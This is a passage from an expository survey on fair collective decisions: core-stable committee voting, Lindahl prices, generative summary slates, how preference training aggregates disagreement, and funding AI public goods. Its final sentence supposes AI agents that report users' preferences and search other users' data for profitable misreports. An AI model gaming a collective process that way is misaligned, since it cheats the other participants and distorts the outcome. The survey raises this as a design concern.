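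For example, suppose four voters fill eight seats, so a seat costs 1/2. Voters 1 and 2 both approve candidates a and b, voter 1 also approves c, and voter 2 also approves d. Voters 3 and 4 approve the same six other candidates. The older rule can elect a, b and all six of the others. Voters 1 and 2 then have two winners each, although giving their half of the seats to a, b, c and d would give them three each. Under the even split, they each pay 1/3 to candidate a, which receives 2/3 in total, more than the 1/2 that a seat costs.

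The harmonic entropy rule allows uneven payments. A voter who splits their budget evenly between their reserve and u winners scores 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u, as in the older rule, and an uneven split scores less. For each committee, the rule considers all payments that meet every condition except the one on losing candidates' supporters, and finds those with the highest total score. It then elects the committee with the highest total.

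We can prove the missing condition by swapping one committee member for another. If a losing candidate's supporters held n/k or more in reserve, adding that candidate would raise the total score by at least n/k. The committee would then be one seat too large, but at least one member could be removed with a loss of at most n/(k + 1). That loss is smaller than the gain, so the original committee could not have had the highest score.

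Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But the swap argument works for any committee that no single swap improves by much, so an algorithm can start with any committee and make swaps until none would raise the score by much. For ten seats, this takes at most 644 swaps regardless of the number of voters, and the total running time is polynomial. The method also finds a committee in the core under the stricter Droop quota.

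#### Prices for whole committees

The theorem also restores a form of Lindahl pricing. *Auditing for Core Stability in Participatory Budgeting* (Munagala, Shen and Wang, 2022) defines a committee as Lindahl priceable if there are personalized prices such that the prices for each candidate add up to no more than the cost of a seat, and any committee a voter prefers to the chosen one costs that voter more than their entitlement. Unlike a Lindahl equilibrium, this definition doesn't require voters to be able to afford the chosen committee. The usual proof of core membership needs only these two properties. Becker and colleagues' payment conditions are stronger, so every approval election has a Lindahl priceable committee.

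A linear program can efficiently check whether a committee meets the payment conditions. A committee that meets them is in the core, but one that fails them might still be in the core. This check is useful to anyone who has to judge a committee that somebody else chose, because checking the core directly is computationally hard, even when no voter approves more than six candidates.

#### The part played by AI

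GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof during a long interactive session with researchers. The researchers were initially aiming for an approximate result, and the model first reached a factor of about 2.065 by rounding a Lindahl equilibrium. They repeatedly prompted it to improve the bound and try other approaches, which led to the payment method. The researchers also suggested trying for the stronger payment conditions, then rewrote and extended the proofs. The proof checker Lean has confirmed the existence theorem for the quota of n/k.

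Epoch AI's *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, part of a set of open problems for AI, classifies the solution as "human + AI". Peters told Epoch AI that he doubted the team would have found the proof without the model, but that the model did not seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

#### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies to approval ballots where all candidates cost the same and voters care only about how many of their approved candidates win. It does not cover projects with different costs, so it does not apply to most participatory budgeting. It also does not cover ballots on which voters rank candidates or assign them different values, and the six-voter example shows that no such theorem is possible when voters assign values. These settings still need approximations such as Song and Nguyen's. Finally, the theorem assumes a finite list of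 candidates, which is a problem when the options are all the statements that somebody could write.

### Generative social choice

Suppose a city has collected thousands of comments and wants a one-page summary that represents residents in proportion to their numbers. Generative social choice uses a language model to write the candidate statements and to predict what each person would think of them. Sara Fish and colleagues introduced the approach, and Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extended it to statements of different lengths and to models that make mistakes. It relies on two kinds of query:

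- A *discriminative query* predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A *generative query* takes a group of people, a rating and a maximum length, and asks for the statement that the most members would rate at least that highly.

#### Balanced justified representation

The fairness standard belongs to a family called justified representation, which protects large groups whose members agree. In its basic form for approval ballots, if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, the committee must include someone whom at least one of those voters approves.

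That standard is too weak for a summary. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one equally long statement for each side meets it but badly misrepresents the group. *Balanced* justified representation therefore assigns each person to one statement, with the number of people assigned to a statement proportional to its length. In this example, the majority's statements must take up nine tenths of the slate. The slate and assignment fail the standard if some group's proportional share of the length could fit a statement that every member rates at or above some level, while every member rates their assigned statement below that level.

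#### Building the slate step by step

Suppose 80 people share a slate of 160 words, so each person controls two words.

1. Start with everyone unassigned and aim for the highest rating.
2. Ask for statements of increasing length that as many unassigned people as possible would rate this highly, and predict who would do so.
3. If a statement has enough supporters to pay for its length, add it and assign that number of its strongest supporters to it. A 20-word statement needs ten people.
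4. When no more statements qualify, lower the target rating by one level and repeat until everyone has a statement.

If the queries are accurate, the slate meets the standard. Suppose a group's share of the slate is large enough to include a statement that all its members would rate 5. The procedure would keep adding statements with enough support until at least one member of the group had a statement they rated 5 or higher, and it would do so before lowering the target below 5.

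If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level and generated statements can fall one level short, the guarantee loses up to three levels, half of a six-level scale. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this loss in the worst case.

Even with perfect queries, these guarantees are weaker than the core. They protect only groups that agree on a single statement, and they ensure only that someone in the group does well. The core protects every group, including groups whose members want different things but could all gain from the same package. The core does not include the balance requirement.

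#### A pilot and four experiments

Fish and colleagues ran a pilot with hundreds of participants on how far chatbots should personalize their answers. Their process produced five statements to represent the views of the US population. The process depended on detailed surveys in which participants rated example statements.

Boehmer and colleagues' system, PROSE, needs only ordinary text from each person. They tested it with GPT-4o on three sets of 80 drug reviews, with a limit of 160 words, and on comments from 41 participants in an online deliberation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, with a limit of 164 words. They compared it with four alternatives:

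- *Topic only*: GPT-4o writes a slate without seeing anyone's text.
- *One prompt*: GPT-4o writes a slate after seeing all the texts.
- *Clustering*: similar texts form groups, and each group gets a statement with its share of the words.
- *Five statements*: a version of PROSE that chooses five statements of any length.

Each cell below gives the average rating on a scale of 1 to 6, followed by the share of 100 test statements that revealed a violation of balanced justified representation.

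| Method | Birth control, all ratings | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42; 19% | 3.87; 14% | 3.39; 10% | 3.54; 5% |
| Five statements | 3.05; 31% | 3.11; 34% | 3.20; 20% | 2.76; 22% |
| Clustering | 3.14; 30% | 3.28; 23% | 3.02; 17% | 2.79; 37% |
| One prompt | 2.76; 65% | 3.10; 36% | 2.75; 39% | 3.06; 13% |
| Topic only | 2.58; 68% | 2.77; 41% | 3.15; 19% | 2.54; 32% |

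PROSE scored best on all four datasets, although its leads in average rating over the five-statement and topic-only methods were not statistically significant on the obesity reviews. The five-statement method did worse even though its slates were two to three times as long, partly because five statements did not cover the full range of opinion.

The experiment's main weakness is that no participant rated a slate. A separate, more expensive GPT-4o procedure estimated the ratings, and its estimates correlated relatively weakly with the predictions PROSE used. This weak correlation makes the evaluation more independent but also raises doubts about how well either procedure estimates what people think. The results are stronger evidence that the step-by-step method beats a single prompt than that people would feel represented by the slates.

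#### The link to Lindahl equilibrium

PROSE gives people equal shares of the word limit but doesn't compute personalized prices. Song and Nguyen connect such slates to Lindahl equilibrium. In their model, an outcome can be a text whose cost is its length, though they report no experiments with text. They assume that any two outcomes can be merged into one that everybody likes at least as much as either original. This is plausible if merging means printing both statements and people judge a slate by their favorite statement, but much less so if it means blending two opposed views into one sentence.

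Their efficient algorithm also needs a list of the alternatives that people will compare with the result. A language model could write that list. If all the statements had the same length and people either approved or rejected each one, Becker and colleagues' algorithm could find a slate in the core. The guarantee would hold only for the statements on the list, and only as far as the recorded approvals were accurate.

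## Applying the method to AI systems and to AI public goods

People with different values may have to share more in an AI system than a slate of statements. To apply Lindahl equilibrium, a developer must decide what to share, who has a claim to it, and how to measure its worth to them.

### Choosing what to share, and among whom

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) discusses single responses, probability distributions over responses, and short lists of responses merged into one answer. A developer could also divide up a training budget or the places in a set of models.

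| What people share | What an entitlement buys | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Response probabilities | A share of the answers to a prompt | A user who asks once sees one answer, not the mixture |
| A slate of models | A share of the places | Small groups may not fill a whole place |
| A training budget | A share of the money or computing time | Half the money rarely buys half the benefit |

To decide who should count, Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system affects, including people who never use it. Developers can then survey a representative sample of these people or let them elect delegates. In practice, many developers have recruited annotators through crowdwork platforms, which gives the entitlements to whoever took the job. Weights can partly correct this. If a group makes up 20% of the population but 5% of the annotators, each of its annotators can receive four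 times an equal share of the entitlements.

### What standard preference training does with disagreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure behaves like Borda voting. A response's Borda score is its win rate, the probability that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, fitting the reward model makes each response's predicted win rate match its actual one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank responses by Borda score.

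Of the ten users in the earlier example, six prefer style A to C and C to B, and four have the opposite order. A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%. A's fitted reward is about 0.27 above C's, and B's is about 0.27 below it. In the ideal case, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. The table is for a model that initially uses all three styles equally often.

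| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 1 | 42.7% | 24.8% | 32.5% |
| Standard training, β = 10 | 93.4% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Nash product, if everyone values C at 0.4 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Nash product, if everyone values C at 0.55 | 11.1% | 0% | 88.9% |

Developers use β to control how far the model drifts from its starting point, but here it also determines how much the four B users get. With strong training, a 60–40 majority gets almost everything. Borda scores also favour bland answers that most people find acceptable over distinctive answers that some love and others reject, so a minority's favourite can lose even to a compromise that nobody loves.

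The result also depends on which responses are compared. Suppose six users prefer A to C and four prefer C to A, so A has the higher score. Then add a clumsy paraphrase of C that everyone ranks just below C. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but C's average rises from 40% to 70% because it always beats the paraphrase. Maximizing the Nash product avoids this problem because it gives no probability to an option that everyone considers worse than another.

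The last two rows of the table describe people with identical rankings, so rankings alone cannot determine the Lindahl equilibrium. The fitted rewards don't solve this problem, because only the differences between them predict choices, so they lack the fixed zero that the Nash product requires. A developer would have to ask people for ratings with a fixed zero.

### Training methods that aim at proportionality

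*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method meant to give each response a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Pairwise comparisons don't reveal these shares, but they set upper limits on them. If 60% of people prefer A to C, at most 40% can rank C first. The method takes the lowest share a response gets in any comparison as its limit and makes the probabilities proportional to these limits.

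For the ten users, the limits are 60% for A and 40% each for B and C. These add up to 140%, so scaling them to total 100% gives probabilities of 42.9%, 28.6% and 28.6%. A and B each get 71% of their first-choice share, and C gets the rest although nobody ranks it first. Some loss is unavoidable because, as Kim and colleagues prove, no method based only on comparisons can always guarantee each of M responses more than 2/M of its first-choice share.

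In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, people preferred the standard method's recommendation to a random film 78% of the time, but the method never recommended at least one film that was some people's first choice. The proportional method reduced the win rate to 60%, but it recommended even the worst-treated film about 49% as often as people ranked it first. Results for a language model with 3 billion parameters were mixed. In a synthetic test with ten colours, the worst-treated colour got 9% of its first-choice share, compared with zero under direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a test of writing styles, the worst-treated style's figure rose from 38% to 50% with almost no loss in win rate, but GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the answers.

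This method uses neither Lindahl equilibrium nor the Nash product. Even with perfect information, it would give the ten users 60% A and 40% B however much they valued C. If everyone valued C at 0.55, both groups would be better off with 20% A and 80% C. The method's ideal outcome can therefore lie outside the core.

#### Giving more weight to groups that lag behind

In federated training, groups keep their preference data private and send only scores to the server that trains the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares training on the lowest group score, the highest, the average, and an adaptive combination that gives more weight to groups with low past scores. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) develops the adaptive method further.

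Suppose one group has averaged 0.8 and another 0.7, and their latest scores equal these averages. Under the adaptive method, a small improvement for the second group then counts about 3.7 times as much as one for the first. Under the Nash product with equal entitlements, it would count about 1.14 times as much (0.8/0.7). The adaptive method is therefore much closer to helping the worst-off first. It also doesn't weight groups by size, so when each country is a group, a small country counts as much as a large one. Its goal of fairness between groups is related to that of Lindahl equilibrium, but it uses neither Lindahl prices nor the Nash product.

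The 2025 results give little reason to prefer the adaptive method to a plain average. When a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters was trained to predict how people in different countries answer survey questions, the two methods often scored the same. A likely reason is that the adaptive method switches to a plain average when its fairness index reaches 0.9, and on two of the main measures the index was already 0.97 or higher before this stage of training. In a ranking task, Srewa and colleagues found that the adaptive method raised the average score from 0.58 to 0.61 but lowered the worst-served country's score from 0.47 to 0.45.

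The 2026 study raised the threshold to 0.99 and tested three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters on international and American opinion surveys. The worst-served group scored up to 28% higher than under plain averaging. There were exceptions, including one test of the smallest model in which training on the lowest score gave a higher average, 0.82 against 0.78. Both studies used a separate model's predictions of each group's answers for training and evaluation, so errors in those predictions would not show up in the results.

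#### Slates of reward models and the Nash product

Another approach is to keep several reward models instead of one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to represent many people's rankings with a few. With five rankings, the six users who put A first would get three and the other four would get two. An efficient algorithm can always give groups that agree on their top responses a proportional number of the rankings, but it's not always possible to preserve every pairwise majority in the same way. These guarantees of proportional representation don't involve prices or utilities.

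*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Nash product as one of two objectives that developers could build into reward modelling. It is a position paper and doesn't specify or test a method.

### What is a group's share of a model?

Conitzer and colleagues also consider a group that finds an AI system unsatisfactory and pools its resources to build another. This is the breakaway group in the definition of the core. It is hard to decide what the group could take with it, because a trained model cannot be divided into shares.

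One version of the core is based on what a group could build with its proportional share of the budget. Another is based on what the group could build for itself with the entire budget, but counts only its proportional share of the resulting utility. The table compares the two for a group containing a quarter of the users, where 100% is the value those users would get from a model built only for their needs with the full budget.

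| How value depends on spending | What a quarter of the budget buys | A quarter of the utility |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 25% | 25% |
| With the square root of spending | 50% | 25% |
| No useful model below half the budget | 0% | 25% |

If returns diminish as in the second row and the shared model gives the group 40%, its members can object under the budget version but not under the utility version. If a useful model has a high minimum cost, as in the third row, and the shared model gives the group 10%, its members could not object under the budget version, because they could build nothing better alone, but they could still object under the utility version.

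The difference explains an apparent contradiction about the Nash product. Kroer and Peters note that Chaudhury and colleagues proved in a 2022 paper on federated learning that the Nash product satisfies the core for all concave utilities, while Kroer and Peters' own example with funding caps shows it failing. The 2022 result uses the utility version of the core. In the capped example, the Nash product gives persons 1 and 2 a utility of 3 each. They can object under the budget version, because their two thirds of the budget would give them 3.5 each. They cannot object under the utility version, because the whole budget could give them 4.5 each, and two thirds of that is only 3.

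The budget version makes more sense when groups could realistically leave, as countries with their own computing budgets could. The utility version protects small groups better when there is a single model that nobody can realistically replace, but it too needs utilities with a fixed zero point.

### When users don't have to share

Giving different users different answers is often the better solution, because an answer that only one person sees is not a public good and doesn't have to be a compromise. In the ten-user example, personalization would give everyone a utility of 1, compared with 0.6 and 0.489 in the Lindahl equilibrium.

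*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a market would provide this even if AI companies had their own agendas. Companies commit to how their models will converse, and each user chooses the most helpful model. For example, a doctor might choose between models from drug companies that each want to promote their own products. If the companies' biases differ enough that some positive combination of their goals matches the doctor's, competition prevents them from hiding useful information. When companies can personalize, every user does about as well as they would with a perfectly aligned model that has the information all the companies share.

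Under the same condition, the market can fail if each company must offer everyone the same anonymous model, as with open-weight models. A company may withhold information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, even if this makes the model useless to all users. Collina and colleagues tested how well their conditions fit survey data, using demographic groups to represent users and language models to represent companies. The condition for personalized models held approximately. A stricter condition that can protect users of anonymous models fit less well, with errors about 40% larger.

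Their model assumes that a user's welfare depends only on that user's own actions, so it doesn't cover answers that affect other people. If an AI system helps one user build a weapon, personalization doesn't protect the victims. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a national government that wants one system for all its citizens and for which adopting two would amount to splitting the country. They also warn that separate AI systems with different goals may come into conflict. It is sensible to personalize tone, style and advice about someone's own life, and to use a collective rule for safety limits, public decisions and the base model that the personalized versions rely on.

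### Paying for AI public goods

Published safety research and freely downloadable models are public goods. Computing time is not, because two projects can't use the same processor hour. People can still decide together which public projects should receive it.

Voluntary funding is vulnerable to free riding. Suppose each dollar of safety research is worth 30 cents to each of ten companies. That dollar creates $3 of value in total, but no company gains by paying all of it. At a personalized price of 10 cents per dollar of research, all ten would want more research. However, a company that claimed to get no benefit would pay nothing and could still read the results. A government or foundation that spends money it already has doesn't need to collect contributions, but people can still lie about which projects they value.

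#### Coordinating donors

Brandl and colleagues consider donors who have already set money aside, so they do not address the problem of people giving too little. They propose maximizing the Nash product with each donor weighted by their contribution. Under this rule, if a donor contributes an extra dollar, total spending on the projects they value always rises by at least a dollar.

Suppose two donors have $1 million each. Donor 1 values only an open model. Donor 2 values each dollar for the open model at 1 and each dollar for safety research at 3. These utilities come from an example by Brandl and colleagues. The rule gives $1.5 million to the open model and $0.5 million to safety research, but donor 2 would do better by staying out and giving $1 million directly to safety research. Donor 1 would then fund the open model alone, and donor 2's utility would be 4 million instead of 3 million.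 Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can always make contributing at least as good as giving directly to one's favourite project.

Some projects also have limited room for more funding, such as a small research group that can hire only two people this year. Kroer and Peters point out that such limits are a major reason for donors to coordinate. When projects have these limits, donors should use Kroer and Peters' Lindahl program for capped projects instead of the Nash product.

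#### Comparison with quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding in 2018 to reduce free riding. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and a matching fund pays the difference. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, of which $9,900 comes from the fund. If one person gives $100, there is no match.

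Quadratic funding is linked to Lindahl equilibrium by the price of adding one more dollar to the project. Each of the 100 donors can add a dollar by giving about one more cent, and their prices add up to $1. In a Lindahl equilibrium, each would pay one cent for every dollar the project receives, for a total of $100 per donor. Under quadratic funding, each pays only $1, so the rule needs a large outside subsidy. If the fund is too small to pay the full match, donors face higher prices and give less than the efficient amount.

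The Nash rule needs no matching fund, but it doesn't subsidize contributions to encourage people to give more. It is safer against fake accounts than quadratic funding, under which someone who splits $100 among 100 accounts can raise a project's funding from $100 to $10,000. Under the contribution-weighted Nash product, splitting changes nothing, because the weights still add up to the same amount. This protection disappears if every account gets an equal entitlement, as might happen in an online vote on an AI system's behaviour.

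### Lying about preferences

Fain and colleagues show how a voter can manipulate a Lindahl equilibrium. In their example, voter 1 values project 1 at 1/3 and project 2 at 2/3, while everyone else values only project 1. With ten voters and a budget of 1, the outcomes are:

| Voter 1's report | Project 1 | Project 2 | Voter 1's true utility | Utility of each other voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
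| Values only project 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.9 |

If voter 1 claims not to value project 1, their whole entitlement goes to project 2, and they still benefit from what the others fund. Voter 1 gains 0.033 from the lie, while each of the other nine voters loses 0.1. With n voters the gain is 1/(3n), so in this example it shrinks as the group grows.

The gain from lying doesn't always shrink as the electorate grows. Suppose voter 1 has the same values, voter 2 has the opposite values, and a million others like the two projects equally. The indifferent voters don't affect the result, so the budget is split in half and voter 1 gets 0.5. If voter 1 claims to value only project 2, the entire budget goes there and voter 1 gets 0.667. A voter needs to know a lot about the others to exploit such a case. Fain and colleagues note that when voters know only the general distribution of preferences,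 the incentive to lie disappears as the electorate grows.

Brandl and colleagues cite a 1980 result by Aanund Hylland that every efficient rule is open to this kind of misreporting unless it is a dictatorship. Standard AI training has the same problem. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three annotators' honest ratings of a response are 3, 6 and 6, which average 5. The first annotator can pull the average down to 4 by reporting 0. Using the median would remove that incentive, but the first annotator's low rating would then have no effect on the result.

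Fain and colleagues address this by choosing the allocation partly at random. Their mechanism scores every possible allocation by how close it comes to passing the proportional fairness test, then draws one, with higher scores more likely. The method comes from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Here it limits how much one person's report can change the probability of any allocation, so a lie can raise the liar's expected utility only slightly. The mechanism could not use the Nash product as the score, because a single report can change it enormously.

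However, the result is only approximately in the core, and only with high probability. The guarantee also holds only if utilities are linear or similar and, roughly, the number of options is far below the square root of the number of voters. With 30 options, that means far more than 900 voters, so the mechanism is of little use to a ten-person team. It also doesn't handle projects with funding caps.

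For large groups, its guarantee limits how much anyone can gain by lying about their preferences, even if they know everyone else's. This would matter if AI agents reported preferences on people's behalf, because an agent with access to data about other users could search for profitable lies far more thoroughly than most people would.
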